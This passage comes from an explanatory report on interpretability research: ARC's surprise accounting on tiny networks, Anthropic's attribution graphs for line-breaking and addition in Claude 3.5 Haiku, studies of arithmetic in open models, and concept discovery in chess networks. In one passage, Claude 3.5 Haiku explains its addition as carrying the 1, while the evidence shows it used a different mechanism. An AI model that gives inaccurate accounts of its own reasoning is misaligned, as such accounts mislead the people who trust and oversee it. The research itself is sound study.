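The calculation also exposes a hidden assumption, that the two numbers differ by more than about 0.05%. On different whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, the network should never be wrong. But if someone used it to compare positive measurements that always agree to within 0.01%, it would give the same answer whichever was smaller, and so be wrong about half the time. Anyone who knew only the measured error rate of 1 in 13,000 would have no reason to expect this.

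### Surprise accounting

ARC also wanted a way to tell when an explanation is complete. In the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the proposal is to add up two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so guessing a coin toss correctly has a surprise of 1 bit. An explanation adds bits of surprise whenever it relies on a fact about the network that could easily have been different.

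ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations. With no explanation, each output could be true or false, so the total is 256 bits. A first explanation notes that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. This takes 1 bit to state and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107. A better explanation notes that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. One of the two halves is therefore always true, so an OR of them is always true. Checking this pattern gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, for a total of 23.

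For the network with ten weights, the account is as follows.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2,048 in each of two wedges | 22 |
| Surprise that remains | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

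The Alignment Research Center (ARC) counts a network as fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, is 10 bits of optimisation. Nobody has measured exactly how many bits were used to select this network, but ARC considers 40 plausible because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. By the same standard, a list of memorised answers can fully explain a network that contains nothing more compact.

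The next network up has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region one by one would already be too wasteful to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the work. ARC's estimate of the accuracy was then about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handmade version that is right 99.99% of the time.

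### The network with 432 weights

A network with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers has 432 weights and an accuracy of 95.3%. Despite substantial effort, ARC has explained only part of it. Neurons 2 and 4 are almost independent of the rest and together track the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 is set to the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 is set to the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it does not.

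| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 7 uses these two to compute how far the latest number falls short of the largest. Neurons 6 and 1 do nearly the same, but each leaves out one recent number when finding the largest. This helps because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this principle to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy.

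These descriptions are approximate and cover five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections and do not match neurons in the handmade network. The approximation errors also matter more in the more complex neurons. ARC therefore cannot derive the 95.3% figure from the weights. It has challenged others to find a method that estimates the accuracy of this network and its close variants at least as well as random sampling with the same computation.

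Several people posted attempts soon after the release, in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement. One of them found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance in the values studied, but the analysis left out ten neurons and did not explain how the network stores the position of the second-largest number. Another commenter found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, and that the output weights convert its angle into a position. When the same person set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. The network's errors therefore seem to come from the smaller numbers, which disturb the hidden state even though they should not affect the answer.

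Jacob Hilton of ARC asked whether such findings could be used to deduce an estimate of accuracy from the weights. In a later comment, apparently from mid-2026, Hilton called the progress "fairly marginal" and wrote that "we are not much closer to succeeding". Nobody appears to have met the challenge since.

### Deduction against sampling

A mechanistic estimate can be made without a proof. A proof about a network has to allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction between its parts, even when most are irrelevant, which makes the guarantee very weak for large networks. The Alignment Research Center compares its alternative to how people reason about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate unless someone points out a pattern.

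The evidence that deduction can beat sampling comes mostly from untrained networks. A simple example of the advantage is a single neuron that computes max(0, x), where x has a standard normal distribution. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average to within about 0.001 by sampling takes around 340,000 samples.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to networks with many layers and random weights. Its method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The method describes the distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances. Later cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate in wide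 networks but slower to compute.

In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows with depth and shrinks with width, scaling roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the number of orders of cumulants the method tracks.

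ARC and the platform AIcrowd then ran a public contest to improve on these methods. In its first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide with 32 layers. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311 entrants on the public results, reports that entries using well-chosen samples stayed ahead of those using only formulas. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed only about fifth. In separate tests, jamesrahenry found that sampling and formulas performed almost equally well at the contest's dimensions, and that formulas did better in wider or shallower networks. The second phase, which closed in October, used networks 1,024 neurons wide with 16 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). That reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which should favour formulas.

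A random network has no learned procedure to explain. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan to solve random networks first and then adapt the methods to each step of training. Wu and colleagues expect that this will require access to a network's training history, because training adds structure that their method does not account for. AlgZoo shows how much difference training makes, since the network that ARC cannot explain has only 432 weights, while the random networks in the main experiments had over 100,000.

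### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC's standard is much stricter than necessary for measuring only the accuracy of the 432-weight network. A computer can run about 45,000 random sequences almost instantly, which is enough to measure the accuracy with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. ARC accepts much of this. It puts more emphasis on matching sampling, which it considers an easier goal, than on full understanding. Its main practical interest is in failures too rare for sampling to find.

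Meeting the standard also might not help a person who wants to know what a network assumes. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) treats an explanation as something for an algorithm to use, which may be as long as the network and as hard for people to read. An algorithm could use such an explanation to calculate an error rate correctly without anyone learning what condition causes the errors.

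A much weaker explanation can be enough to find one false assumption. The commenter who set the smaller numbers to zero learned something about when the 432-weight network fails, while most of its neurons were still unexplained. Someone could follow up straight away by making the smaller numbers larger or more numerous and checking whether accuracy falls.

Showing that a network has no other false assumptions is harder. The eleven neurons without a clear description could depend on conditions that hold in nearly every random sequence, and a good account of the other five would not reveal those conditions. ARC could rule this out for the ten-weight network because its analysis covered every possible pair of inputs. Showing that a network is safe on inputs nobody has tried requires an analysis nearly that complete. So far, ARC has achieved this with confidence for a network with ten weights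 and with some doubt for one with 32.

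## How language models count characters and add numbers

Researchers have worked out parts of the procedures that language models use for particular tasks, such as deciding where to break a line of text and adding two numbers. Both tasks suit this work because anyone can check the right answer and vary the input systematically. Nobody can yet explain a language model as completely as ARC explained its smallest networks.

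### Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers that each layer uses and adds to. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's, and layers of neurons transform each list separately.

Researchers disagree about how readable single neurons are, and many work with sparse dictionaries instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the kind that Anthropic trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The dictionary receives the numbers that enter each layer of neurons and has to reproduce the numbers that come out. Each of its features computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs zero if the sum is below a threshold. Training adjusts the features' weights to reduce

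loss = reconstruction error + λ × activity penalty.

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the real outputs and the dictionary's. The penalty grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token. Training does not label the features, so researchers have to work out what each one represents, mostly from the texts that activate it.

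The researchers then use these features to build an attribution graph for one prompt, in five steps.

1. They run the model on the prompt and record its activations and attention, meaning which tokens drew information from which others.
2. They replace the layers of neurons with the dictionary and add a correction, called an error node, wherever the dictionary's output is off. The result now gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.
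3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one. With attention held fixed, this is the first feature's activity times a constant, so an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give a push of 1.5.
4. They remove the features that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.
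5. They group similar features by hand and give each group a name.

The reconstruction loses some of the original computation. The reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was about 22%, where 0% would be a perfect copy. In a smaller, 18-layer model, a dictionary without corrections predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Error nodes fill the gap, but no one can interpret them. On a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model detected that the request was harmful.

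Holding attention fixed also hides why information moved from one token to another. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer to features that mark the correct option, but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

A dictionary can also reproduce the right numbers using different steps from the model's. In a toy model whose workings were known, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* showed that this kind of dictionary could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and that the activity penalty can encourage this. Researchers therefore treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their graphs gave satisfying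 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line length, so a model trained to predict such text has to predict where each line ends. This is difficult because the model's input doesn't state how many characters each token contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. They replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks well by the third line.

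In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the line should end, and the model gave a newline (the token for a line break) a probability of 0.79. A programmer would count the characters, subtract the count from the line limit and compare the result with the length of the next word. The model does something equivalent but represents the numbers quite differently.

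The model starts with the token lengths stored in its embedding table. Each attention layer has several heads, which draw information from different tokens, and five heads in the first layer roughly count the characters in the line so far. Each of these heads draws on the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then shifts to the most recent tokens, so how much it still draws on the newline indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head in effect multiplies that number by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects the result if recent tokens are unusually long or short. For example, a head that stays on the newline for four tokens contributes an estimate of about 16 characters during that time.

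The heads shift at different points, so their sum distinguishes more lengths than any one of them could. The five heads together predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Adding heads from the second layer, for a total of eleven, raises this to 0.97.

To see how the model stores the character count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. Ten features in a sparse dictionary cover this curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50.

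Representing the count along a straight line instead of a curve would cause two problems. The 150 points would have to be either very close together or spread over a huge range of values. The count would also be hard to compare with the width, because attention heads compare two things by multiplying their representations. If the count i and the width k were plain numbers, the product i × k would keep growing as the line of text got longer, with no peak as i approached k. A probe that assumed a straight line still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so anyone relying on that probe could have missed the curve.

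The comparison is much easier on a circle. Suppose the count is a point at angle wi and the width is a point at angle wk, where w is a constant. If a head rotates the count by a fixed extra angle wε and then multiplies the two points together, coordinate by coordinate, the products add up to

cos(w(i + ε − k)),

which is largest when k − i = ε, or in other words when exactly ε characters remain. The networks that learned modular addition used the same kind of expression to pick out the right answer. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but waves of this kind describe it well. They capture at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible description with the same number of dimensions.

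Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that carry out this rotation. The activations at each newline contain the width of the line it ends, so a boundary head draws strongly on the last newline when the current count is a little short of that width. A single head's response rises and falls, so it can't distinguish every distance from the line's end. The first head they examined responds in much the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs is different for each number of remaining characters. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist.

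In its later layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the likely next word along perpendicular directions. Plotting one on the horizontal axis of a chart and the other on the vertical axis would similarly let a straight line separate the words that fit from those that do not. The researchers fitted a flat boundary of this kind to averaged activations and tested it on real text. It scored a randomly chosen line end higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time.

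Anthropic's researchers first looked for this procedure with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They did not know that they had to distinguish the count from the width, or expect the width to be stored only at the newlines. They learned which quantities to look for from the dictionary's features, which were also confusing until the researchers tested them on text with controlled line widths. The failure of the first search is good evidence that the model's makers did not know the procedure. It is less clearly new to humanity, since counting, subtracting and comparing are ordinary steps and the wave encoding is standard mathematics. Gurnee and colleagues also point out a resemblance to mouse brain cells that respond to particular places and to nearby walls.

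### Testing the explanation

To check whether the model uses the curve, the researchers deleted the directions that contain it from one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline but changed little elsewhere. For comparison, the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions.

The researchers also used patching on the "aluminum" example. They subtracted the average activations for a count of 42 and added those for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model ended the line. The same two tests worked for the number of characters remaining. The account of how heads build up the count rests more on the heads' weights and attention patterns.

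Several parts of the procedure remain unexplained. The model has to infer the line width from earlier lines of slightly different lengths, and Gurnee and colleagues did not determine whether it uses the longest of them or some weighted average. They also did not study how the model allows for uncertainty in its count or handles several plausible next words of different lengths. The final step must involve more than a flat boundary, because many words consist of more than one token. The whole procedure also depends on predicting the next word, a much larger process that they described only in terms of features.

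### A false assumption about "@@"

After identifying the heads that measure the line, the researchers looked at what else those heads do in a wider range of text. Some heads that normally look back from one newline to the previous one sometimes looked back to the characters "@@" instead. This happened in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program. In a diff, "@@" marks the edges of a header, and a line of code can follow it, so it may make sense to start counting there.

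The researchers then inserted "@@" into the prose of the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. The heads now drew partly on "@@", which disrupted the newline prediction. The procedure had a hidden assumption that "@@" appears only where a count should restart. This assumption holds in diffs, and it rarely causes errors in prose because prose almost never contains "@@".

To test whether any unexpected characters would have this effect, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions, half of which repeated one character. Most strings lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters were not clearly more disruptive than mixed ones. Most of the strings that seriously disrupted the prediction were ones that programmers use as delimiters. Besides "@@", the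 researchers list ">>", "}}", two vertical bars, a semicolon with a vertical bar, two backticks, and a backtick with a comma. Strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to lower the probability of a newline more.

The researchers call these cases "visual illusions", by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. The effect also appeared when they asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Its answers were consistent with measuring length only from "@@" onward.

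A tester could have found the same fault without looking inside the model, by having a computer try all of the about 9,000 pairs of printable keyboard characters. The hard part is thinking of that test among all the others one might run. The researchers got the idea from what they knew about the heads, and did not need the full geometry of the curve. The detailed results come from one prompt, and a misplaced line break does little damage, but this is still a clear case of people finding a false assumption by first studying a mechanism and then building an input to break it.

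### Reproductions in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models with public weights. It wrapped 1,000 web documents to lines of 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained probes to read the character count from each layer.

| Model | Breaks predicted correctly | Layer where the probe did best | Probe's R² |
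|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 |

The models that predicted line breaks well also had smooth curves, and about three dimensions captured most of the variation, compared with six in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The count was easiest to read at a later layer than in Claude, where it was already clear after the first two layers. Size does not explain which models learned the task. The largest GPT-2 got 19.7% of breaks right, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m, and T-Tech suspects that the difference comes from how much wrapped text was in each model's training data.

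T-Tech did not intervene on the models or try the "@@" test. But *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) deleted the directions that held the count from the fifth layer of another model, and the error in placing breaks at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 characters to 22.5. So Claude does not seem to be the only model that uses such a curve for line breaking.

Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models for bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found clean curves when the quantity could be read from the tokens themselves. When a model had to combine information from several positions or work out a meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear order. The rotation of one curve against another was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models.

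### Adding 36 and 59

Attribution graphs show what each of Claude 3.5 Haiku's parallel paths contributes to the sum 36 + 59.

- A rough path takes approximate sizes, such as "near 36" and "near 60", and produces "the sum is near 92".
- A precise path takes only the last digits, 6 and 9, and produces "the sum ends in 5".

The model then combines the rough estimate, 92, with the last digit, 5, to get 95, the only nearby number that ends in 5. The graph also contains a path of intermediate precision. If the mechanism consisted only of the other two paths, it would rely on the rough estimate being within about five of the true sum. With an estimate of 88, the model would answer 85, which is closer than 95, and would be off by exactly ten.

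The precise path depends on features that work like entries in an addition table. One of them is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model cannot go straight from the digits to their sum. A feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, u(a) + v(b), and the feature is active when this input is above zero. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then u(1) + v(4) and u(2) + v(3) are both positive, so their total is positive. The same four terms make up u(1) + v(3) and u(2) + v(4), so at least one of those is positive too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model has to detect particular pairs first, and can then group the pairs that share a result.

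The researchers tested the paths by suppressing parts of them. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disabled the precise path but left the rough one mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features produced 91, which has no similarly simple explanation.

The addition-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model used the feature to predict it. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had learned a general component for addition that it used for implicit sums as well as explicit ones.

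When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the usual method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. The reply is partly right, because the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but the suppression test is evidence against carrying. If a carried 1 had determined the tens digit, disabling the path for the last digits should have disturbed the estimate of the sum's size, but it mostly did not.

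The mismatch arises because training on text taught the model to give the explanations people usually give, and separately shaped weights that produce right answers, without forcing the two to agree. A person who trusted the model's explanation would look for mistakes in carrying, when the model is more likely to estimate the size of the answer badly.

### Waves or rules of thumb?

Two earlier studies of addition seem to contradict each other. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that these models use a version of the Clock, the procedure that adds by rotating around circles. In their account, the models represent a number *a* by nine values: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Plotted together,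 these values form a kind of helix.

The circle with period 10 represents the last digit. On it, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. The two add up to 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5 of a turn, where 5 is. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 0.95 of a turn.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations in GPT-J with values calculated from the nine-value formula. At best, this restored 86% as much of the right answer's score as using the real activations did. A general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions restored 74%. They also found that certain attention heads bring the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. But they could not isolate the central operation that combines the two numbers' helices into the helix for the sum.

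Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama3-8B to do most of the arithmetic it can do. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. Each rule slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and the right answer gets the highest score because it fits the most rules or the strongest ones. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to some rule, though people had chosen the list of possible rules in advance.

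The researchers tested the rules by removing neurons (ablation). When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Removing 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer made Pythia-6.9B fail almost completely. The rules developed gradually during training, and there was no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

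In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, but the rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The mistakes showed no sign of a single missing rule, and a person cannot identify one condition under which a mechanism like this fails.

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest, because one describes how the model represents numbers and the other describes what single neurons do with them. For example, the wave cos(2π(s − 5)/10) is 1 when a sum s ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so a neuron that computes this wave and is active only when its value exceeds 0.9 also follows the rule "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues found features that resemble the neurons in both studies and showed how the rules feed into one another, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics". Some of their features,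 such as those for sums that begin with 9 or 95, do not reduce to waves with those periods, so the waves are probably not the whole mechanism.

The choice of tool also affects which explanation a researcher reaches. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, five research organisations warn that sparse dictionaries can "shatter" geometric structure. A dictionary is trained to reproduce the activations with few active features, not to keep a helix intact, so it may produce a table of separate cases. Each attribution graph also covers only one sum, whereas the helix appears when researchers compare many sums.

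In a later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found 28 neurons that add numbers in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer. The neurons form separate groups, each of which computes the sum for a wave with one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This brings the two accounts closer together, because the neurons are few and specialised, as Nikankin and colleagues would expect, and they work with waves, as Kantamneni and Tegmark would expect. Other models may differ. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained on addition from scratch reliably developed circular representations when the answer was split over several tokens. When the answer was a single token, whether they did so depended on the optimiser.

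The same 28 neurons also handle dates and times. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama works out which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Llama represents the months in a circle, but it does not get the answer by moving halfway round it. When they patched activations from "6+8=" into other questions about months, the model tended to answer February, and when they patched in the other direction, it often answered 14.

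This also showed where some of the model's mistakes come from. It was right on 82% of questions about months when the interval was at most a year, and most of its errors came when the answer fell in the following year. Feucht and colleagues patched activations from questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, into ordinary sums. In 63% of cases, the model then gave the correct total, such as 30, which showed that it had added correctly but failed to turn the total back into a month.

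## Systems that outperform experts, and what experts learned from them

People already know how to count characters and add numbers, so researchers who study how a network does these tasks know roughly what a correct procedure looks like. Other networks do things that no expert could do or explain. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo surprised both Lee and the commentators with move 37. The move might have come from an idea that people lacked, or only from calculating further ahead than a person can.

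Researchers can test whether such a system contains knowledge that people can use by extracting something from it, teaching it to experts, and checking whether the experts do better on new cases. Even if they do, they may not have learned the system's procedure. They may have learned a cue that tends to go with the right answer, and that cue may depend on different hidden assumptions from the network's.

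### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) showed that probes could still read many human chess concepts from its network's activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that in another strong chess network, such concepts were easier to read in early layers (up to 85% accuracy) than in deeper ones (50% to 65%). The deeper layers may use ideas that have no human name, or they may store familiar ideas in a form that the probes could not read, as happened with the Othello network.

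Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without naming them in advance, which probes cannot do. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible lines of play, so for each position they compared the line it chose with lines it had searched and rejected.

A concept vector v is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. To score a position for the concept, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector that gives a higher score along the chosen line:

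v · zₜ⁺ > v · zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line. For plans that aim to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of the weights zero.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 after the chosen move and 2, 3 and 4 after the rejected one. The vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both qualify, since the first gives scores of 5 and 3 and the second gives −1 and −4. One comparison is not enough to distinguish them, so the researchers used many steps and several rejected lines for each vector.

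The researchers searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because any difference between the versions must have developed late in training. They then applied two filters.

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. They trained this "student" on some of those positions and tested it on others, with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.
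- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error, however many they used. This eliminated another 27.1% of those that remained.

Fewer than 2% of the vectors passed both filters. The novelty filter is a fairly weak test of whether an idea is new to people, because it only compares the idea with grandmasters' games, and a player may understand an idea that hardly ever comes up.

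### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The grandmasters next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but without a name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

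| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect, a split between gains and losses at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because this pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one measurement. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still suggestive.

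The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers in this experiment tended to look strange, and so searched harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players this strong look for unusual moves anyway. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student network.

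In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn push weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are familiar ideas in chess, but the grandmaster called the way this concept used them "not natural". After the teaching phase, the grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

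The grandmasters probably gained a better sense of which plans are worth considering. They did not learn how AlphaZero's weights and search select those plans, and Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only roughly. The study is still stronger evidence that a network contains ideas new to people than the work on arithmetic, in which every procedure turned out to rest on familiar mathematics.

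### Whether a chess network looks ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the procedure learned by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network plays strongly even with the search switched off, when it processes each position in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they asked whether the network considers future moves or only recognises promising patterns on the current board.

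The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace the activations for one square at a time. They took the replacements from a version of the position with a piece altered so that Leela's answer changed but the weaker network's hardly did.

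Patching the square of the player's second move (h4 in this example) in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right answer by an average of 1.88, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the most influential other square had an average effect of 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. If the network only recognised patterns, there would be no obvious reason for h4 to matter more than most other squares, since nothing lands there until White's second move.

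Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the future move back to the square of the immediate one. When they set this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe read the square of the future move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

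These results show that the network uses information about future moves in hard puzzles, but not how it finds those moves. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

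The network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network ended there. They found 8,648 hard puzzles in which some intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The same selection rules yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In 45.6% of the failures, the winning line ended in checkmate.

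Patching, ablation and probes gave much the same evidence of look-ahead in these failures as in the solved puzzles. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the failures, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68%. The network also has a separate output that predicts who will win, and in 97% of the failures this output rated the position after the right move more highly.

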